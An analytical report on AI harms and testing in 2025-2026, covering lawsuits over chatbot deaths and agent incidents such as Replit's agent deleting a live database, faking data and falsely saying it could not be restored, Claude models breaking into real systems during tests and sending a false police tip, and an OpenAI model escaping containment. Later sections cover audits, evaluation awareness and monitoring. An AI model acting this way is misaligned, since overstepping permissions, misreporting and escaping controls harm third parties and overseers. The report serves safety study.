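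Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, as Florida had in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety. That charge depends more on what OpenAI knew and told the public than on whether ChatGPT caused a particular death. The states also argue that some safeguards are easy to get around, and cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI was trying to make users dependent.

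California's courts have grouped many of the private cases into one proceeding. One of the newest is about Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. Tech Justice Law (2026), the advocacy organisation behind several of the suits, accuses OpenAI of negligence that led to his death. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*) that ChatGPT had led his son to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer. He said that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. If his account is right, software that searched only for explicit talk of self-harm might not have flagged those exchanges.

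The claims in these lawsuits are allegations, and in December 2026 it was still unclear whether courts would hold OpenAI responsible. The lawsuits can't show how common such harm is, because lawyers and families bring the worst cases. The lawsuits may reveal more about what the company knew, since courts can order it to hand over internal documents.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. A coalition of 40 attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that the company's limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them.

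They were also worried about the stored conversations. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reported that the proposed $10 million deal placed no privacy limits on the buyer, and that 42 attorneys general were trying to stop the sale. This is a serious difficulty for any builder that hopes to find rare harms by studying real use. To find one troubled user in a thousand, the builder has to search many private conversations, and if it keeps them, a later owner may use them for very different purposes.

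## Models that take actions: incidents of 2025 and 2026

An *AI agent* is a model that can use tools such as a web browser or a programming terminal. It can do harm directly, for example by deleting a file or submitting a form before anyone has read what it wrote. A chatbot that gives a troubled person bad advice does harm only through what that person then does.

An agent works in a loop. The model reads the task and a record of everything done so far, then writes a command. Software runs the command and adds the result to the record. A person may look only at the outcome after several hundred steps.

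Agents are harder to test than chatbots because each step an agent takes can depend on how other people's computers respond. A builder can store a million prompts, but not a working copy of every website with its forms, passwords and staff. An agent tested in a replica meets only the obstacles that somebody thought to build, and testing it on the real web can do damage.

The first people to use an agent are often the builder's own employees, who may give it access to email and company systems, and their use can produce useful warnings. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes Anthropic's findings that its model Claude Opus 4.6 in rare cases sent unauthorised emails to complete tasks. In an internal pilot, the model also aggressively acquired authentication tokens, which are digital keys to an account or service.

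### The deleted database at Replit

Paying customers had a similar problem the year before. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building a product with a coding agent from Replit. He told it not to change any code, but according to the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), the agent deleted his live database and fabricated data that hid the error.

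The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the database. Fortune (2025) reported that he tried anyway and got the data back, so the OECD's description of the loss as permanent is wrong. If he had believed the agent, its false message could have done more damage than the deletion.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote that such a deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible." The deletion was possible because an agent working on unfinished software could also write to the finished product's database. Replit seems either to have relied on the agent to follow instructions or not to have considered what would happen if it didn't.

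Replit began separating the two kinds of database automatically. Analytics India Magazine also lists a one-click restore from backups and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change code. The separation is the most important change because an agent without access to the live database can't delete it, even if it disregards a written instruction such as Lemkin's order to leave the code alone.

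Testing the agent in a sealed copy of the system would almost certainly have exposed this risk. Replit could have filled a database with invented customers, told the agent to leave it alone, and given it faulty code to work on for a few days. Even without a test, Replit could have removed most of the danger by keeping the agent away from the production database. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin recalled that the first rule his chief technology officer taught him was never to touch that database.

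### Sealed tests that were not sealed

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic began checking its own tests two days later and published the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

The tests were *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model tries to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside company that supplied the test environments. In six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had contacted two of them by the time it published, and neither had noticed the break-in.

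Anthropic acknowledged that a test containing only fictional targets can appear low-risk, and concluded that it needed to change how it thought about such threats. It regarded the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a failure to make the model behave as intended. There is a good argument for this, since Claude had received false information about where it was. But the models did not all respond in the same way to signs that the targets were real:

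- Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three, recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real and continued the attack.
- Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation.
- The newest, an internal research model, stopped once it had evidence that its target was real.

Anthropic was cautiously encouraged by this order but warned that it had not run a controlled comparison. The caution is right, because if the three responses had been assigned to the three models at random, they would still have come out in order of the models' age one time in six.

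Other evidence about Mythos 5 is less encouraging. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran similar exercises with internet access deliberately switched on, a standard practice it has since ended. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

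The rate of nine in 43, about one run in five, is not comparable with the one in 23,500 in Anthropic's review, because many of Anthropic's runs may never have had a working internet connection. The low rate across all of Anthropic's runs is therefore weak evidence of what Claude does when it can reach the internet.

Anthropic had believed that it was already using a sealed copy. An engineer could have found the mistake before any model used the test machine by trying to open an outside web page from it. A sealed environment would have prevented the break-ins, but tests in it could not have fully shown whether a model stops when it discovers that a target is real, because a model in a sealed copy is correct if it concludes that it is in a simulation.

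### Finding the incidents afterwards

Anthropic's first search missed a batch of transcripts. While assembling records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, it found a fourth break-in, by an early version of Opus 4.6. The company's discoveries came long after the events:

| Event | Date in 2026 | When Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 | January | August |
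| Earliest of the other three break-ins | April | 24 July |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

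This is reassuring, but finding four known cases is a weak test of a search. A method that detected only 47% of such incidents would still have a 5% chance of catching all four. The wide search makes a large number of undiscovered break-ins unlikely, but it can't exclude a few.

### The false tip

In the third event in the table, Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about open homicide cases. Claude filled in the form as if it were someone who might know something about a murder, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The website marked the message as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police.

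Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the submission. It had taken 72 days to find the tip and another nine to report it. Landymore (2026) reported in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* that the police called the delay "unacceptable". They said their safeguards had limited the impact, but that this did not make it less serious for an AI system to present invented information as if it came from someone with knowledge of a homicide. Police officials later met Anthropic's representatives.

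The tip was one of several cases in the report Anthropic published on 9 October. Claude had also exploited a flaw in a server's software, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal and the cases were much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

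Most of the cases Anthropic found were what it calls "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the report gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred, so readers can't tell how often Claude does this.

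Training could easily encourage agents to persist past obstacles. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for finishing a task and nothing for stopping at an obstacle. A workaround that succeeds half the time then earns half a point on average. If graders catch one attempted workaround in ten, they must deduct more than 5 points for each one they catch to make stopping the better choice. A builder that wants agents to keep trying after ordinary errors also has to teach them to distinguish those errors from obstacles where they should stop.

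### What Anthropic changed

In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kinds of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. By October, however, Anthropic had acknowledged that its alignment training was not yet sufficient for skills such as search and computer use, and was changing that training, according to Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*.

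Anthropic also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. This decision is stronger evidence of a changed belief than the report's wording, because it makes realistic tests of web agents harder to run. Anthropic says the new tools blocked every case it described, but it already knew about those cases.

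Anthropic's previous monitoring improvements had focused on a different danger. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that blocks a model when it tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. Haiku 4.5 didn't need to escape to send the tip, because its assignment involved real websites.

Testing the model on a sealed copy would probably have revealed the false tip. Anthropic could have saved a few hundred pages with sensitive forms, disconnected the submit buttons, and counted how often the model pressed them. It could have predicted that a random selection of web pages would include some with such forms. A copy would reveal less about flaws in other people's servers, because a builder can't reproduce a flaw it doesn't know about. It can plant one, but then it learns only about that kind of flaw.

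The warnings from Opus 4.6's internal pilot also count as evidence that was already available. They had shown that a Claude model might seek access nobody had given it, though they did not predict a false murder tip.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's earlier rules focused on released models. Its May 2026 governance framework covered the risks of internal use only "in some cases". Much of a separate safety framework dated from 2023, when, according to Axios, many of the concerns were theoretical.

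The Hugging Face incident led OpenAI to change its research procedures first. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. The company had focused its monitoring on staff use and the largest training runs, which it considered most dangerous, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. It now required monitoring for all training and evaluation involving tool use above a certain level of capability. The monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models used to generate text.

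Despite these precautions, an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment on 20 September, and the mechanism for stopping it failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

During the pause OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its researchers' concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Anthropic used the same word for the problem less than two weeks later. In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI had launched an update to GPT-4o despite its testers' unease.

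The rules OpenAI published in November require a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release, so employees no longer get access to a new model just because it hasn't been released yet. Resignations and public pressure in the same months may have contributed to the rules, but the rules address the failures of that summer and autumn quite closely.

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). For research jobs, OpenAI can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

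Under the August procedure, staff could take up to an hour to pause a job after the monitoring system detected a possible problem. OpenAI aimed to alert them within 30 minutes, and they then had another 30 to rule out a false alarm. An agent that acts every five seconds could take 720 actions in an hour, but only seven in 35 seconds. The 35 seconds are counted from the order to pause, though, so the improvement depends mostly on how quickly people or software give that order.

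OpenAI has also introduced *safety cases*, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about a system's risks, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the September pause, calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous for AI. A safety case requires the builder to state why it thinks a model is safe, so a reviewer can look for false assumptions. For example, Anthropic assumed that the test machine had no internet access, and a reviewer could have asked it to demonstrate this.

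A sealed copy was of limited use to OpenAI for the same reason it was to Anthropic: the September model escaped from an environment that OpenAI had already restricted. OpenAI could have found evidence of the gap by having people or models attack a replica with nothing valuable outside it, and in August it was already investing in automated attacks of this kind. It could also have practised stopping a harmless job, although a drill might not have reproduced whatever made the stopping mechanism fail in September.

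The new review before staff use has to rely on tests from the research stage, because no employee has yet used the model for ordinary work. OpenAI could reduce this problem by first giving the model to a few employees, without letting it send email or change live systems, and reading the records of its use before giving it to more people.

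## Tests that could have found these problems before launch

The tests that builders ran before these launches were mostly too small, too short or too unlike real use to reveal the problem. Since 2024, researchers have developed methods that try to correct each of these weaknesses. The most important check is to compare a method's results with what happened after a launch, but few researchers have done this.

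### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

If a builder tries 1,000 prompts and sees no harmful reply, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate of harm. That limit doesn't account for how close each prompt came to producing a harmful reply, and some may have come much closer than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to use that information.

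A language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's *elicitation probability*. Much of the danger comes from the few prompts where it is highest, and a larger set of prompts will usually contain one with a higher probability. Extreme-value theory describes how this maximum grows with the number of prompts. Engineers also use the theory to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

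The forecast takes four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of every test prompt, for example by sampling many replies to each, and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*).
2. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, note the fraction *S* of test prompts that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line, ln *S* = *a*ψ + *b*.
4. Extend the line to the size of the deployment. The riskiest of *n* prompts should have the score at which *S* = 1/*n*, which is ψ = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*. Convert that score back into a probability.

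The straight line amounts to assuming that ln *p* for the riskiest prompt shrinks towards zero by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in prompts. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴ and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, so the forecast keeps shrinking it by a quarter:

| Number of prompts | Chance that the riskiest one produces harm |
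|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 180 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 50 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 18 |

A builder that sampled one reply to each of the 1,000 prompts would probably have seen nothing wrong.

Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous substances, asking how to make it. They used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale), compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by an average factor of at least 3,000. Even these misses were small in absolute terms because the probabilities were so small,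 but a builder should not rely on a single such forecast.

The method was much more accurate at forecasting how likely a model was to pick a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question, with an average error of about 15%.

Jones and colleagues did not check any forecast against a real launch. They used the same generator for the prompts they tested and the prompts they made forecasts about, but after a launch, attackers adapt to the model and ordinary users find new uses for it. Someone also has to name the harm before the method can be used. It could have helped OpenAI estimate how bad ChatGPT's worst replies to people in crisis might get, but only after OpenAI had decided to measure those replies.

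### Automated audits

*Automated audits* have one model test another over many turns to look for failures that a forecast from single prompts would miss, such as what Bing Chat did after an argument. Anthropic released Petri, a tool for these audits, in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

The tester starts with a *seed*, a short description of a situation. An auditor model invents a user to fit it, talks to the target model, and makes up the results of any tools the target tries to use. A judge model then scores the transcript for faults such as deception. *Inspect Petri*, the documentation from Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that now develops the testing tool, lists more than 170 seeds, including one about sycophancy towards a user in a manic episode.

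Petri is used for exploration, while its companion tool, Bloom, measures how often a model does one particular thing. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages: a model analyses a description of the behaviour, writes many scenarios that might provoke it, acts them out with the target, and judges the results. To check the tool, the researchers compared ordinary models with versions given secret instructions to behave in one of ten odd ways. Bloom distinguished the two in nine cases. In the tenth, the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the one instructed to do so. The best judge model's scores correlated at 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts.

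These checks show that Bloom can detect a habit that someone has deliberately added. They don't show how often users will encounter it, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they generally don't know how common any behaviour is. If a model is sycophantic in 20% of Bloom's scenarios, the rate in real conversations could be far lower, because Bloom generates those scenarios to provoke sycophancy. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that repeated audits are also hard to compare, because Petri generates different details each time.

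A more serious weakness is that models can often tell an audit from real use. According to OpenAI, this has already affected the results of alignment tests. Researchers measure this by showing a model two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asking which is real. A model that could not tell them apart would pick the audit half the time.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, found that a model judging realism picked Petri's coding audits only 4.6% of the time. This rose to 32.8% when they gave the auditor real system prompts, tool descriptions and code. The same materials hardly helped in a scenario where the model being tested could prevent its own shutdown, because the story was suspicious however realistic the details were. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little* describes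 a similar result for long audits of sycophancy, where individual messages became more realistic but the plot still revealed that it was a test.

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had the auditor draft several versions of each message and keep the one the target model rated most like real use. The audits then passed for real use 26% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.6, up from 10%, but only 6% of the time with GPT-5.5, up from 1%.

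More realistic audits also revealed different faults. In ordinary audits, the harmful request was often blatant and Sonnet 4.6 refused it. When the auditor put the harm inside routine work or built up to it gradually, Sonnet 4.6 went along with it more often, sometimes after noting the problem in its reasoning. During long tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 claimed to have done things it had not done. But GPT-5.5 behaved better in the realistic audits, and Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated on coding tasks. So a builder can't correct for an unrealistic audit by assuming the model will behave somewhat worse in real use.

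Greater realism can also weaken a test. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes changes that made Claude models much less likely to say they were being tested. But the changes also made the opportunities to misbehave less obvious, and some models overlooked them.

None of these publications compares an audit's scores with the rate of the same behaviour after launch. OpenAI came closest. It built tests from incidents involving a model that worked on long tasks, and found that improvements on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. However, OpenAI could write the tests only after the incidents had happened.

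### How simulated users differ from real ones

An audit also has to imitate users, which language models do not do very well. *AutoSim* (2026) found that simulated users of a search assistant wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8. Telling the model to write tersely changed the length, but a classifier could still easily tell the two groups apart. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks and also found a large gap between simulated and real users.

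Simulated users are also easier to please than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that the simulators gave uniformly more positive feedback. More capable models were not necessarily better at imitating people. A polite, easily satisfied simulated user would rarely have started the arguments in which Bing Chat turned hostile.

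In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in four countries bring customer-service tasks to an AI shopping agent. They chose the tasks so that the agent's average success rate with simulated users was 50%. Its average with Americans was close, at 45.2%, partly because larger errors in opposite directions offset each other. The agent succeeded with Americans on 30.8% of the tasks it had failed in all five simulated attempts, and on only 39.0% of those where it had succeeded in three of the five. Chance may explain some of the gap on the tasks it had failed all five times, since an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task would fail five times in a row about a third of the time.

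The simulation was also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with an average error of 20.3 points, than for speakers of Standard American English, with an average error of 11.7. The agent succeeded 39.4% of the time with the first group and 50.6% of the time with the second. A builder that used only simulated users would not have learned that its product worked worse for the first group.

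Test results also depend on which model simulates the user. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only that model, the agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points, more than many updates to the agent would produce.

### Replaying past conversations

A builder with an existing product can test a new model on what real users wrote instead of inventing users. OpenAI researchers began publishing work on this in December 2025. Their method, which would have exposed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, has a new model write the next reply in past ChatGPT conversations. A grader model labels the replies for faults, and the rate of each fault becomes a forecast of its rate after launch. After launch, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations and compare the results.

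In a replayed conversation, the new model has few clues that it is being tested, because real people wrote the messages. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, and it labelled 5.1% of the replayed ones as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and almost all of those from traditional evaluations.

This method has by far the best record when checked against later use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5 across about 1.3 million conversations from four launches. In 13 cases, a type of forbidden content became at least 1.5 times more or less common with a new model. The replays correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those cases, compared with seven for the difficult prompts that OpenAI normally uses.

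Most of these forecasts were retrospective. The ones for GPT-5.4 came closest to a real prediction, although the researchers improved their method after the model's release and revised the forecasts before looking at the outcomes. Four of the 20 behaviours they tracked show how mixed the results were, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
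|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating what a tool did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusions, mania or paranoia | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

The first two forecasts correctly predicted large changes. The other two concern the harms in the lawsuits against OpenAI, and both predicted a slight improvement, but the actual rates rose. The rise in the last row may be partly chance because it is based on few cases, but the rate of encouraging emotional reliance was about three times the forecast.

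Overall, the replay forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that each behaviour would be as common as it had been with GPT-5.2. They were closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours. Williams and colleagues point out that many rates barely changed, and that among those that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the forecasts did better in 8 of 11. Forecasts are most useful for these larger changes, but a builder deciding whether to launch doesn't yet know which rates will change, so it can't tell which forecasts to trust.

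The replays can't measure behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages. In a product that receives a hundred million messages a day, such behaviour could occur up to 500 times daily. Each replay also tests only one new reply. Even if that is the fortieth reply in a conversation, the older model wrote the previous 39, so the replay can't show how a quarrel that the new model would have started at turn five would have developed.

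Williams and colleagues replayed the work of AI agents without touching live systems by having another model imitate the tools. At first, a judge mistook the imitation for a real session 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model also had the record of the original session, a matching copy of the code, past tool results and read-only access to some services, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge were guessing. They tested the method on coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, and it might work less well on the open web, where Claude sent its false tip to the police.

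Old conversations also don't reflect any change in what people write once they have the new model. This mattered less than one might expect for GPT-5.4, where the largest error remaining with a perfect simulation would have been a factor of about 2.5. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar products released a few months apart. A company that adds voice or memory for the first time would probably see a bigger change.

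The method doesn't work for a first product, such as ELIZA. Outsiders can use public collections of conversations instead of private data. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data.

### Trials that last weeks

A replay shows what the model writes but not how months of reading it affect a person. To measure that effect, a builder needs to randomly assign volunteers to the old or new version, wait, and ask about things like loneliness, sleep and time spent with other people. Around 1,600 people would need to complete the trial on each version to give the builder an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, about the size of the effect of blocking chatbots for two weeks.

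A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily recruit that many, so the main drawback is delay. It could run long trials only for changes in personality, voice or memory, and release ordinary bug fixes without them. Dropouts are a harder problem, because the volunteers who stop answering surveys may be the ones doing worst.

In the four-week chatbot trials described earlier, researchers tested either an existing product or a model they had altered for the experiment. The trials included no forecast of a later launch's effects, so they provide no evidence of how accurate such a forecast would be.

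### Analysing use without reading every conversation

A builder also needs to know what people use the product for. *Clio* (2024) describes Anthropic's system for learning this from millions of conversations without staff reading them. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out personal details. The software groups similar summaries, discards small groups, and describes the rest. Another model then checks each description for any remaining private information, as *CLIOPATRA* (2026) explains.

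Clio produces a map of how people use the product. Such a map might have shown Microsoft, during its trial in India, that people were chatting with Bing for fun. Because Clio measures real use, its results don't need a later check as a forecast does, but they can only inform the launch of the next version.

Its privacy protections also hide rare problems. If the software drops any group with fewer than 50 conversations, a sample of a million conversations will show nothing that occurs less often than once in 20,000. Grouping by topic can also hide problems, since conversations with a man who wrongly believes he has made a historic discovery in mathematics may end up in the same group as conversations with students doing homework. *CLIOPATRA* presents an attack that gets around the privacy protections and extracts private information from the descriptions.

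### Stopping rules fixed in advance

In a staged release, somebody has to decide what the early results mean, often when the company is eager to continue. With a *stopping rule*, the company decides beforehand which harm to look for, how many conversations to check and how many cases of that harm will halt the release.

Suppose the old version of a chatbot gives a dangerous reply in 1 conversation in 10,000. The builder checks the first 50,000 conversations with the new version and will stop if it finds 10 or more dangerous replies. If the new version is no worse, it should produce about 5, and the builder would stop by mistake about 3% of the time. If it is three times as bad, it should produce about 15, and the builder would stop about 93% of the time.

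The rule also has to include how often the builder will check. If the builder applies the same limit to ten separate batches of 50,000, the chance of stopping a sound version at least once rises to about 28%. The builder must then either raise the limit or accept more false alarms.

A stopping rule works only for harms that appear quickly and someone has chosen to count. None of the builders in the earlier cases seems to have published a numerical stopping rule before a launch, so there is no public record of how well one works. Releasing to a whole country first, as Facebook could have done in Poland, would also let a builder see how authors respond, which an ordinary A/B test can't measure.

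### The cheapest test for each case

These are the tests that would probably have revealed each problem with the least effort. The last column gives a rough judgement of how likely each test was to find the problem.

| Case | Cheapest adequate test | Did it exist then? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA: users confiding | Experiment with a few dozen users | Yes | Fairly high |
| YouTube: false videos | Pay people to check a few thousand recommendations | Yes | High |
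| Tay: repeat function | Six hired adversaries for an afternoon | Yes | High |
| Tay: learning from trolls | Simulated crowd of hostile accounts | Yes | Low |
| Facebook: worse feeds | Ask users in the existing trials | Yes | Fairly high |
| Facebook: angrier party posts | Launch in one country and wait several months | Yes | Medium |
| GPT-2: little disinformation | None before release | – | – |
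| GPT-3: unexpected kinds of misuse | Pilot with more varied customers | Yes | Low |
| Bing Chat: hostility | Read the complaints from India, or pay twenty people to hold long conversations | Yes | High |
| GPT-4o update: flattery | Show both versions a few hundred bad ideas | Yes | High |
| ChatGPT: bad replies to people in crisis | Test conversations written by clinicians | Yes | High |
| GPT-4o: distress at its removal | None before months of use | – | – |
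| Replit: deleted database | Sealed copy with invented customers | Yes | High |
| Anthropic: break-ins during tests | Try to open an outside web page from the test machine | Yes | Very high |
| Claude: false tip to police | Saved copies of web forms with no working submit button | Yes | Fairly high |
| OpenAI: escape in September 2026 | Attack a replica of the environment | Yes | Low to medium |

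Most of these tests use old methods, such as paying people, asking users a question or reading complaints, and nearly all would have cost very little compared with the product. The newer methods are most useful where a few hundred trials are too few, or where nobody has thought of the failure yet.

### Hindsight and the cost of testing for everything

These tests are easy to name because the failures have already happened. Before launch, the Tay team would have seen the repeat function as one feature among many, and flattery was one of many ways an update to GPT-4o could have gone wrong.

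If a builder lists 500 conceivable failures and spends two days writing a test for each, the work will take one person about four years. A large company has enough staff for that. But if a sound model passes each test 99% of the time, it will pass all 500 less than 1% of the time, and an average launch will raise five false alarms. Someone has to investigate each one, and after a few dozen the staff may stop taking alarms seriously. A small company may reasonably decide that it can't do this for every release.

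A builder is most open to criticism when it had a specific reason to run a test. Microsoft had such a reason with Tay, as did OpenAI with flattery and Replit with its customers' databases. Weizenbaum is less open to criticism because he was one academic with a research program, not a company preparing a product for millions of people.

Researchers who re-create a failure afterwards face the same difficulty. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (Slocum, Palan and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the kinds of behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in using public models, but acknowledged that this succeeded "only because we knew what we were looking for". OpenAI's discovery that replays would have revealed calculator hacking has the same weakness, because the researchers already knew about it when they ran the audit.

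A builder can measure its foresight by writing down its predictions before seeing the results. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered a prediction that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 ChatGPT replies, and their later audit found none. This was a fairly easy prediction because the model was so similar to the last one, and the result is only as reliable as the audit's ability to detect new kinds of fault. If builders published such predictions for every launch, outsiders could count how many of the later problems had been predicted.

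## Why warnings were overruled, and what later moved decisions

A better test helps only if someone who can delay the launch sees the result and believes it. In several of these cases, a tester, customer or colleague had noticed the problem beforehand, and the builder launched anyway. Their warnings failed at different points in the decision process.

### Where the warnings stopped

People outside a company rarely know which team to complain to. The complaint from India about Bing's chatbot stayed on a support forum, and the people preparing the launch seem never to have read it. Microsoft could have prevented this cheaply by assigning someone to sort complaints from the trial.

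Even a warning that reaches decision-makers can be overruled if it doesn't fit a category of risk that blocks launches. In April 2025, OpenAI's launch-blocking tests dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also tested its models for deception and hallucination (inventing facts), but it used those results more to track progress than to stop a launch. A tester who found the new chatbot too eager to please had no blocking test to cite. Builders usually base these categories on dangers they already know about, so new kinds of problems are the least likely to fit.

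OpenAI wrote that it had always valued hands-on testing in red teaming and high-level safety checks, and was now learning to value it for judging a model's behaviour too. In other words, it would have taken seriously an expert who got the model to explain how to make a weapon, but would have treated an expert's dislike of the model's personality as only an opinion.

OpenAI then had to weigh that opinion against test scores. In the newsletter Interconnects AI, the researcher Nathan Lambert estimated that OpenAI looks at hundreds of signals before a release, and admitted that "Relying on qualitative judgments feels risky!" But the number of good scores matters less than it seems to. If a flattering model and a sound one are equally likely to do well on a maths test, even a hundred good scores on such tests are no evidence about flattery. Under the invented rates used earlier for the April update,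 testers object to a sycophantic model six times as often as to a sound one, so their objection would be better evidence about flattery than all hundred scores together.

Managers also have a personal reason to prefer numbers. If a launch goes wrong, a manager can show colleagues the favourable scores. But a manager who delays a launch because someone is uneasy, and then finds no problem, has nothing to justify the delay. Facebook's memos show that a proposed fix may also have to avoid lowering the company's preferred metric.

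An earlier success can make a warning seem unnecessary. Microsoft was more confident in its chatbot Tay because users in China had responded well to its earlier chatbot, XiaoIce, although nobody had tried very hard to make XiaoIce misbehave.

Competition makes companies reluctant to delay a launch. Microsoft announced Bing Chat one day after Google announced its chatbot, Bard, and reportedly after OpenAI had advised Microsoft to slow down. The dates don't prove that competition drove Microsoft's decision. But a rival's definite launch date is easier to weigh than the unknown results of another month of testing.

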